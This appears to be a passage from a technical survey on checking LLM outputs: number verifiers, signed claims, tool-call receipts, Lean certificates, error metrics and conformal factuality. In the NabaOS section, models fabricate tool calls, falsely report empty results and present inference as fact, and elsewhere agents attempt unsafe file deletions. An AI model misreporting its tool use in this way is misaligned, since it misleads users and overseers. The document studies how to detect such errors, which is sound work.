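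Versions matter because each theorem covers a single claim set and a single policy. Solatorio recommends fixing versions and keeping audit logs. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a stricter record for decisions that must comply with regulations, such as tax calculations. An AI system supplies its answer with a machine-checkable proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the specification, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The commitment goes on a ledger that allows additions but no changes, so nobody can later claim that a different version approved the answer. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to establish whether the inputs are authentic and whether the specification is correct.

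The last entry covers changes made to the text after checking, as well as counterfeit badges. Suppose the verifier checks "5.692" and the page then formats numbers for German readers, so the screen shows "5,692". An English reader would read this as more than five thousand. The developer should apply all formatting before the verifier checks the text. A browser's translation feature can still change the page afterwards, and the application may not be able to prevent this.

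### Whether anyone has proved the code

The phrase "Formally verified" in Solatorio's repository refers to the paper's theorems, which are about an idealised verifier and have only proof sketches. The repository's front page lists no proof files, and its build instructions do not use a proof assistant such as Lean. A machine-checked proof could exist elsewhere, but neither the paper nor the front page mentions one. Until someone publishes such a proof, developers should treat the software as tested but unproved.

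Besides confirming a few simple steps, a proof in Lean would have required Solatorio to define "stricter" before proving monotonicity, because Lean rejects a theorem that uses an undefined term. Writing that definition would probably have revealed the problem with decimals.

Such a proof would cover only a Lean version of the verifier, so someone would also have to show that the TypeScript and Python packages behave the same way. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a post by a company that sells software testing, argues that production code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions, even if a verified design exists. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support it. PCN's core is also short enough for a careful reviewer to check by hand, so a developer with limited time would gain more from the six entries in the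 table than from such a proof.

### What a signed claim adds

PCN's proofs take the claim set as given. As an optional extension, Solatorio proposes cryptographic checks that a claim really came from its provider.

The simplest is a digital signature. The provider signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A good signature scheme is *unforgeable*, meaning that an attacker who has seen signatures on records of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new one.

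Signing every row of a large table separately is inconvenient, and a *Merkle tree* lets the provider sign the whole table once. Let $H$ be a hash function such as SHA-256, which computes the fingerprints. For a table with four rows $r_1, \dots, r_4$, the provider computes $h_i = H(r_i)$ for each row and then combines the fingerprints in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

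The symbol $\|$ means that one fingerprint follows the other. The provider signs only the root. To show that $r_3$ belongs to the table, the data tool sends $r_3$ together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and the verifier checks that

$$H\big(h_{12} \,\|\, H(H(r_3) \,\|\, h_4)\big) = \text{root}$$

Changing a digit in $r_3$ would change the result. Each check on a table with about a million rows needs only 20 extra fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

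Solatorio's theorem assumes that the signature scheme is unforgeable and that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Under these assumptions, an attacker can make the verifier accept a tampered claim only with negligible probability. According to the proof sketch, an attacker who succeeded would have either forged a signature or found two inputs with the same hash.

The theorem applies only if the verifier actually checks the signature or the Merkle proof. The sample code would discard both, because its table of claims has no field for them. Several further conditions belong on the list:

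- **The private key stays secret, and the verifier has the right public key.** A thief with the private key can sign anything.
- **The signature covers the whole record.** If it covers only the value, an attacker can move a signed 5.7 from the Philippines to another country.
- **The root comes from the provider.** Solatorio's sketch asks for a signature or a Merkle proof, but an attacker can build a Merkle tree for a false table. The proof is useful only if the verifier knows that the root is authentic.
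- **The record is current.** If the provider revises 5.7 to 5.6, the signature on the old record remains valid, so the verifier also needs an expiry date or a version number.

Even with all of this in place, the signature proves only who issued the record. The figure may still be mistaken, and the model can still attach the record to the wrong sentence. If the data tool's operator, rather than the World Bank, signs the record, the signature guarantees only that the tool returned it.

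Signatures and PCN complement each other. Solatorio points out that a signature protects data on its way into a system, but not once a language model rewrites the values. PCN checks the last step, from the claim set to the screen. The main obstacle to combining them may be institutional. Solatorio warns that data providers who fear liability may hesitate to take part, and a signature makes it harder for them to deny responsibility for a figure.

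### Receipts for tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system for developers who control the software that calls the tools but can't get the data providers to sign anything. Unlike the receipts that Hu and colleagues designed, which tie a statement to its passage and log, Basu's receipts record what each tool returned, so a program can compare the model's account with it.

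NabaOS works in four steps:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out.
2. The software creates a receipt with the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts, such as the sender of an email. It seals the receipt with an HMAC, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The model doesn't have the key.
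3. The model writes its answer and labels each statement with its type of evidence and the receipt it relies on. The types include direct tool output, inference and absence.
4. A program checks each statement against the receipt. If the model writes that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the statement. If the model writes that there were no emails, the receipt must show zero results.

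Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, and 1,200 of the scenarios contained a planted error. The paper reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False report that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
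| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

Each type of error had 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, which is 87.2%, not 91%. The paper's rates for the four languages average 91%, so one of the two sets of figures must be wrong. Both averages are much higher than the 68% detection rate of the best competing method in the test, but the exact rate is unreliable.

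The HMAC also covers less than Basu claims. The printed formula includes only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time. It omits the number of results, which Basu says can't be changed without invalidating the HMAC. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change that number from 3 to 5, and the HMAC would still be valid. Including every field in the formula would fix this.

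An HMAC is also weaker evidence for outsiders than a digital signature, because anyone who can check an HMAC has the secret key and could have created the receipt. An HMAC protects the developer against fabrications by the model, but it wouldn't convince an auditor who suspects the developer.

Basu states that NabaOS doesn't protect against a tool that returns wrong data. Answers with its highest rating, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7% of the time in the test, and most of the exceptions came from errors in the tool's output. The test scenarios were synthetic, so the figure is little guide to how often real tools are wrong.

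### When a tool misdescribes its own result

A tool can also work correctly and describe its result badly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't mention the limit. Neither a model nor a verifier can tell from this text that 4,752 documents are missing.

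Jeffries identified four such defects and wrote a clear version of the output for each. The word search within a document stopped after a million characters, but the tool reported searching the full text. Lists of results ended without notice. Estimated page numbers looked exact. Documents and scanned pages were numbered separately, but the output didn't show which numbering a number belonged to.

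The experiment used 40 cases, ten for each defect. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered each case five times with each version of the output, making 1,200 runs. Separately, Jeffries wrote a false answer for every case and asked three language models acting as verifiers whether the tool output supported it. The first two columns of results leave out the eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading.

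| What the output hid | Unsupported answers, original wording | Unsupported answers, clear wording | False answers accepted, original wording | False answers accepted, clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search stopped early | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The list was incomplete | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system applied | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

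For the first three defects, the wording changed all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. The verifiers had correctly checked the answer against the text they were given, but that text was misleading.

A further test used 46 false answers that the models themselves had written. When the verifiers saw only the tool output, they accepted 96% of these answers when asked whether they were supported, and 98% when asked whether they were correct. Adding the missing facts lowered acceptance to 61% under the first question and to zero under the second. The verifiers could therefore recognise these errors, but only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answers were correct.

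PCN's deterministic verifier has the same weakness. Suppose the archive has 4,772 documents from 1920, but its tool shows only 20 and returns a claim with the indicator "documents dated 1920" and the value 20. The model writes "The archive has 20 documents from 1920" and tags the number. The values match exactly, so the reader sees a badge. A digital signature on the claim and a receipt for the tool call would both be valid too. The tool's labels therefore belong in the trusted base together with its data. A better tool would return two claims, one for the number of documents shown and one for the number that exist.

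Clear wording did little to stop the models from confusing the numbering systems. They still gave document numbers as scan numbers, even when the output labelled them correctly. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the difference. In PCN, the application could put the name of the data source in each identifier and reject any tag that refers to the wrong source.

Jeffries chose the experiment's cases from known failures in one system, so the percentages don't estimate how common these defects are. The models couldn't make further tool calls, which might have revealed the missing results. The clear version often included instructions as well as facts, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the effect of the facts alone is unknown.

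To find such defects, Jeffries also suggests having a coding agent list every place where a program turns a tool's result into text and compare that text with what the code did. On the archive's software, two agents found 12 defects that Jeffries had not recorded. The method also found defects in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the correction. This audit would be a good addition to the table for PCN, alongside the direct query that checks the data tool.

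### Declaring assumptions in four tiers

Some assumptions will disappear as proofs improve, and others will always need testing. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, makes this distinction explicit for systems that attach Lean proofs to a model's output. A certificate is valid only if Lean's kernel accepts it and every axiom behind it appears on a declared list. The list has four tiers:

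| Tier | Example | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | The three that EG-VAR also permits | No, they are the foundation |
| Standard mathematics not yet proved in the project | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Yes |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Yes, according to Koomullil |
| Judgements by models or people | A passage supports a statement | No |

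Koomullil is probably too optimistic in expecting the third tier's assumption about hashes to become provable once someone has formalised SHA-256 in Lean. A formal description of SHA-256 wouldn't show that attackers can't find collisions, and nobody has proved that they can't. Cryptographic assumptions are likely to stay on the list for a long time.

Across 22 types of certificate, Koomullil finds five assumptions in the fourth tier and names the evidence that a developer should keep for each.

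| What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rewordings that should keep a text's meaning do so, and those that should change it do so | Results on a separate set of paraphrases |
| A model correctly judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a statement | Agreement with experts on a separate set of examples |
| The separate statements extracted from an answer add up to the whole answer | The share of answers that a program can reconstruct |
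| A model's confidence in a reasoning step doesn't exceed the chance that the step is correct | Agreement with human grading of the steps |
| Repeated answers are independent samples | Records of the random seeds and of the model's state |

Each entry also has conditions for use and a schedule for new tests. For the judgement about support, Koomullil recommends testing every month and whenever the model or the documents change. Similar schedules would improve the PCN table too. A developer could repeat the forged-record test whenever the application gets a new tool, and compare a sample of figures with the source after each data release.

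### Testing one of the assumptions

Koomullil's certificate for sourced answers shows how much can depend on the fourth tier. A model splits an answer into statements, and a second model judges whether the source passages support or contradict each one. Let $W_s$ be the share of statements with support and no contradiction, weighted by importance, and $W_c$ the share that at least one passage contradicts. The system publishes the answer only if

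$$W_s \ge \theta_e \quad \text{and} \quad W_c \le \theta_r$$

Lean proves that every published answer satisfies the second condition. This follows directly from the rule, much as PCN's soundness follows from the way it awards badges. The proof doesn't show that the model judged the contradictions correctly. The thresholds also allow some errors. With $\theta_r = 5\%$, an answer with 25 equally important statements can be published with one contradiction, although the certificate records that contradiction.

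Koomullil tested the system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers. Koomullil then introduced a contradiction into 300 of them, for example by negating a statement, and kept the 264 in which at least two of three models recognised a contradiction. Another 203 answers had no planted error. GPT-5 judged the statements.

| Method | Planted contradictions caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
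|---|---|---|
| Certificate, $\theta_e = 50\%$ | 100% | 6.4% |
| Certificate, $\theta_e = 90\%$ | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction check without the support condition | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Certificate with its original settings | 100% | 45.0% |

Catching every contradiction is a good result, but GPT-5 was also on the panel that chose the 264 answers, so the test probably left out many contradictions that GPT-5 would miss. The simpler check without the support condition did almost as well, missing six more contradictions and blocking four fewer answers.

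The 6.4% figure also comes from a revised protocol. Koomullil ran three versions of the study and rewrote three of the six hypotheses before the last version, after finding that the data couldn't satisfy them as written. The original settings required 90% support and judged each passage separately, which blocked many answers that combined facts from two passages. The final version judged all the passages together and lowered the threshold to 50%. Both changes are sensible, and Koomullil documents the revisions openly. But because of them, the fact that all six hypotheses passed is weak evidence, and the false-block rate needs a test on new questions.

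Koomullil's certificate for actions by AI agents depends on no axioms, not even Lean's standard ones. It permits an action, such as deleting a file, only if the action satisfies rules that people have written. In a test with 18 unsafe actions, it blocked 12, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 5. It missed the other six because the rules were incomplete, although the proofs were correct. Five were deletions within the limit that the rules allowed, and the sixth broke a condition that the rules for that task left out.

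## Testing a verifier and measuring its errors

PCN's theorems don't establish how often the model attaches a number to the wrong claim, how many correct numbers it leaves untagged, or whether the installed code follows the formulas. The answers depend on the software, the model and the questions people ask, so a developer has to test the whole system to find them.

### Three measures

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 numbers from real answers. Reviewers read the full sentence containing each number and decide whether the number is right, without seeing the verifier's label.

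| | Badge | No badge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for its sentence | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong for its sentence | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The *false-verified rate* is the share of badges that are on wrong numbers. *Coverage* is the share of right numbers that get a badge. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong numbers that get no badge, whether or not they get a warning.

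$$\text{false-verified rate} = \frac{20}{875} \approx 2.3\% \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{855}{950} = 90\% \qquad \text{catch rate} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\%$$

Of all 1,000 numbers, 5% are wrong, so a badge cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 2.3%.

The false-verified rate also depends on the model. If $w$ is the share of numbers that are wrong, $\kappa$ the coverage and $u$ the catch rate, then

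$$\text{false-verified rate} = \frac{w(1-u)}{w(1-u) + (1-w)\kappa}$$

With the same coverage and catch rate, the false-verified rate would be 10% for a model that gets 20% of its numbers wrong and about 0.4% for one that gets 1% wrong. A developer who switches models therefore has to measure this rate again, even if the verifier stays the same.

When a model is often wrong, a verifier must catch nearly all of its wrong answers for the accepted answers to be reliable. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a verifier for questions about financial covenants, the conditions in a loan agreement. It accepts a model's answer only if the answer agrees with the result of a formula that another model wrote. The models under test were between 24.1% and 97.0% accurate, yet 99.0% to 99.9% of the accepted answers were correct. For the least accurate model, this means the verifier accepted only about 0.3% of the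 wrong answers.

Published studies define the same terms differently. In *FinVerify*, coverage is the share of answers that the verifier accepts or rejects, so rejecting a correct answer doesn't lower coverage. Precision is usually the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 100% minus the false-verified rate.

### A test plan

The cheapest tests are generated cases that try to break each stated property. Software engineers call this property-based testing.

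| Property | Cases to generate | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Numbers just outside the permitted range | A badge |
| Completeness | Every permitted way to print a claim, with the right tag | No badge |
| Fail-closed | Missing tags, unknown identifiers, "nine" for 9, lookups that time out | A badge |
| Monotonicity | One number under a strict policy and a looser one | A badge that the looser policy removes |
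| Renderer robustness | Check marks and HTML in the model's text | Anything like a badge beside an unverified number |

The expected label should come from a separate program, preferably one that uses decimal arithmetic. Otherwise the tests may repeat the verifier's own mistakes.

Tests that use purely random numbers rarely find the interesting failures. The monotonicity lemma fails when two numbers round to the same value at two decimals but not at one, as 5.451 and 5.449 do. If the claim and the displayed number are both random values between 0 and 10 with three decimals, they round to the same value at two decimals about once in 1,000 pairs. One in ten of those pairs falls in an interval that contains a boundary for rounding to one decimal, and in half of these the two numbers are on opposite sides of it. A random test would therefore find the failure about once in 20,000 tries, but a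 generator that starts at the boundaries would find it almost immediately.

The next step is mutation testing, which means putting deliberate faults into the verifier and checking whether the tests detect them. If every test still passes after a fault is added, a test is missing. For example, a developer could change the matching rule so that it rounds both numbers instead of only the claim. The earlier test with 6.4 and a claim of 5.7 detects this fault, but tests that display only whole numbers miss it. Other useful faults include searching the whole claim set instead of looking up the tag, ignoring the word "thousand", and keeping a badge from an earlier check.

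A developer can also easily make wrong-claim and wrong-period cases by taking a correct sentence, such as "Philippine GDP grew by 5.7% in 2024", and changing the year, the country or the indicator but not the tag. PCN will put a badge on every altered sentence, as its design implies. These cases are the main test for a verifier that also checks meaning.

Real errors are a good source of such cases. *FinVerify* classifies 190 wrong answers by AI agents to financial questions. In 76%, the main fault was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and in 17% it was a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Only two were mainly arithmetic or sign errors, so redoing the agents' calculations would have caught very few. One agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Another used the wrong income table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States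 had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The shares are rough because a language model classified each error in a single call and nobody checked the results by hand.

A test set should pair each faulty case with a correct version, because a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty cases alone. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier of AI agents' work on 637 such pairs, covering 13 kinds of fault. It detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct versions. The verifier is fail-closed, since it counts any requirement still undecided when its budget runs out as unmet.

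Planted errors must look like the data around them. In *FinVerBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 visible errors that the researchers had planted in financial statements, with no false alarms on 43 clean statements. But the altered figures weren't rounded, so the model could have spotted them by their extra decimals, and performance dropped when the researchers rounded them.

The last part of the plan is a random sample of ordinary answers labelled by people. Reviewers need the question, the whole sentence and the claim's indicator, entity, period and unit. Two people should judge each number independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

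Labels from other sources also need checking. FinanceBench, a widely used set of questions about company filings, lists its reference answers in two files. *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), a self-published study by Tesseract Academy, found that 15 of the 51 numerical answers it could compare differed between the files by a factor of exactly 100. For example, one file might have 1.9% and the other 0.019. A developer who scored a verifier against the wrong file would count correct percentages as errors.

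### What a clean result proves

Suppose reviewers check 120 badges and find no errors. If the true false-verified rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{120}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ independent cases,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
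|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

EG-VAR's 120 correct answers out of 120 are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.5% on similar questions. To establish an upper limit of 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 badges without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. If they found one error, they would need to check about 4,700 in total.

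The cases must also be independent. If a model misreads the year once and then writes ten numbers for the wrong year, the ten errors have a single cause. Reviewers can avoid this by taking one number from each answer.

*VeriFin* reports no wrong acceptances in any of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but the strength of this evidence varies with the number of answers accepted. When the verifier accepted only ten answers, the fewest in any combination, the 95% interval for the share of accepted answers that are correct runs from 69.2% to 100%. When it accepted 560, the most in any combination, the interval runs from 99.3% to 100%. These intervals are two-sided, so they are slightly wider than the one-sided limits in the table.

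Even the 560 acceptances measure only how reliable the badges are, not the catch rate. They came from GPT-5.5, and the published counts imply that it gave only three wrong answers in that dataset. The verifier rejected all three, but a verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers could also reject all three by chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, gave about 460 wrong answers, and the verifier rejected all of them. This means it accepts at most about 0.65% of that model's wrong answers. A weak model is therefore useful for measuring the catch rate, although a strong model is still useful for measuring how reliable the badges are in practice.

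### Why hard cases give no everyday rate

Deliberately difficult cases help find faults, but the share that fail doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the tester decides how many of each kind to include. If a developer writes 100 wrong-period cases, PCN will badge all 100. In ordinary use, if the model gets the period wrong in one of every 200 badged numbers, these errors contribute 0.5 percentage points to the false-verified rate.

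More generally, let $f_i$ be how often an error of type $i$ occurs in ordinary answers, and $m_i$ the chance that such an error gets a badge. The share of all numbers that are wrong and have a badge is

$$\sum_i f_i\, m_i$$

A tester can estimate $m_i$ from hard cases but needs ordinary answers to estimate $f_i$. A clean run on 3,000 hard cases doesn't establish that the verifier's error rate is at most 0.1%, because users may meet a kind of error the tester never thought of.

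Sanayei and colleagues test their verifier on planted faults and, using different episodes, on a sample of 100 personal-assistant tasks in which people judged 2,586 requirements. In that sample, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the verifier found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of the requirements it reported as unmet were in fact unmet. The tasks were simulated, so these figures may not carry over to real users.

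### Language models as verifiers

A language model can check statements that no fixed rule covers, but its reliability has to be measured on similar questions. In *Trust but Verify*, one model answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into three to five statements. A second model challenges the weakest statement, and the first defends it. The exchange ends when the second model accepts or rejects the argument, or when it has taken 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it.

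The table compares the accuracy of accepted answers with that of all other answers.

| Test | Answering model | Checking model | Share accepted | Accepted answers correct | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
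| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, acceptance by Haiku was a useful sign that an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers accepted by the same pair of models were less accurate than the rest. The researchers think this happened because Haiku challenged answers it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The strongest pair still separated good answers from bad ones on that exam, so the failure came from a poor match between the checking model and the questions. Even so, 41% of the answers the strongest pair accepted were wrong.

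Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were correct, so a collapsing gap can't warn a developer without reference answers, as the researchers suggest it can, at least as stated. A developer needs labelled questions from the intended subject before relying on such a verifier.

A simpler method also did well on GPQA Diamond. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers. This retained 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the retained answers were correct, though it needed eight model calls per question instead of about three. Both methods approved the answer on only 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

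### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced *conformal factuality*, a method that lets a developer choose a limit on the error rate when the scoring model's own error rate is unknown. A program splits an answer into separate statements, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold with a calibration set, a sample of answers whose statements people have labelled.

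For each calibration answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the lowest threshold at which every remaining statement is correct and stays so at all higher thresholds. With $n$ calibration answers and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the method sorts these values and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 50 calibration answers and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 46. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 50, its own value is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 46 is 46/51, or about 90.2%. In that case the threshold is high enough to remove every wrong statement, so

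$$P(\text{every remaining statement is correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This step assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new case among the calibration cases wouldn't change any probabilities. The method can still reach the target with poor scores, but it has to delete more statements.

Unlike PCN's soundness, the guarantee permits errors in up to one answer in ten, and it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It also holds only on average over all questions and calibration sets, so the error rate could be much worse for medical questions than for geography. A strict target also needs a large calibration set, because the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be at least $1/(n+1)$. A limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 labelled answers.

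Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, now a very old model. They labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. For short biographies, deleting about half of the statements raised the share of answers with no false statement from under a third to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

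They treat an answer as factual if each of its statements is factual. This works better for biographies than for arguments, where deleting one step can leave the next unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning.

Later studies found that the guarantee often fails when real use differs from calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the method on statements written by GPT-4 and applied it to other models. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, with a large drop on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true statements with plausible false ones. Adding similar false statements to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty.

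An empty answer counts as factual, so the method can meet its target by deleting every statement. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of answers with at least one statement left and the share of true statements that are kept. The second measure is close to coverage for PCN.

The guarantee can also fail when the calibration and test data cover different subjects. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports an error rate of 14.8% against a target of 5% when the researchers calibrated on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

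Calibration may not hold even when the model and the kind of questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, which controls how spread out its probabilities are. They used a related method that returns a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one 90% of the time. On one benchmark, the sets from eight small models included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when calibration and use had identical settings. With different settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. Other combinations of settings did little harm, and some exceeded the target.

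The experiments cover only multiple-choice and classification tasks, so the size of the effect on free text is unknown. Even so, a developer who relies on a conformal guarantee should recalibrate after every change to the model or its settings. Alternatively, the developer can calibrate under each likely setting and use the strictest threshold, but this produces larger answer sets.

### Deterministic checks on financial answers

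The Tesseract Academy study measured how well a simple number check works when it uses no language model. FinanceBench includes 2,400 answers from 16 model set-ups, and people have labelled each one as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The study used the 1,617 answers that contained a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong. Its main check was whether the figure appeared on the page the benchmark lists as evidence.

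This check flagged 57.4% of the wrong answers. Removing the flagged answers raised accuracy from 68.8% to 78.0%, but the check also flagged many correct answers, often because the answer was a calculated ratio that doesn't appear on any page. When the check searched the whole filing instead, it flagged only 3.6% of the wrong answers. A filing contained a median of 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 for an evidence page, so a wrong figure usually matched a number in the filing by chance. These results support comparing each number with one named claim, as PCN does.

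The study also tried excusing a missing figure if simple arithmetic on the page's numbers could produce it. This excused 629 of 638 answers, and the excused answers were wrong more often than the rest. A verifier for computed values therefore needs the formula that the question requires. Checking only the sums that a model wrote out was more precise, with 91% of flagged answers wrong, but it flagged only 1.4% of answers.

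Tesseract Academy has published its code and says that two commands reproduce every figure. The main result is probably optimistic for real use, though, because the benchmark supplied the right page, which a working system would have to find itself.

*FinVerify* compares periods, units and formulas as well as values. The table converts both studies' published figures to the three measures. The language-model judge read the same agent answers as *FinVerify*.

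| Verifier and test | False-verified rate | Coverage | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract Academy, evidence page | 22% | 69% | 57% |
| Tesseract Academy, whole filing | 31% | 96% | 4% |
| *FinVerify*, totals from company filings | 0.2% | 96% | 99% |
| *FinVerify*, 67 FinanceBench questions | 12% | 64% | 82% |
| *FinVerify*, agents' longer analyses | 23% | 41% | 89% |
| Language-model judge, agents' longer analyses | 44% | 93% | 37% |

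*FinVerify* performed best where companies had filed labelled figures and the relationships between them. Its 0.2% error rate there comes from one wrong answer among 485 acceptances, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%. On the agents' analyses, nearly a quarter of its acceptances were wrong. Its final decision is deterministic, but language models still had to extract the agents' claims and match them to the tables.

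The comparison with the judge favours *FinVerify*, because the judge couldn't read the filing tables. The researchers also derived *FinVerify*'s error categories from the 190 wrong answers they used in this test. The labels may partly explain the four wrong acceptances on FinanceBench. In one, the verifier accepted −3.0 where the reference described a decline from 24.6% to 21.6%.

*VeriFin*'s perfect record also needs careful interpretation. Its developers built the 600 filing questions from the same calculation relationships that the verifier uses to check answers, and 19 of its 59 metric definitions are specific to FinanceBench. Both choices are reasonable for a prototype, but they make the tests easier than new questions would be. The system also rejected correct answers, for example when it checked a fiscal 2025 figure against 2026 data.

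A test outside finance found a similar difference between structured values and prose. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, tested a system for reports on damaged medical devices. The system uses fixed rules to compare dates, identifiers and numbers with the source, and scores free text by how similar its meaning is to the source. It detected over 83% of the invented structured values and 72% of the invented statements in prose.
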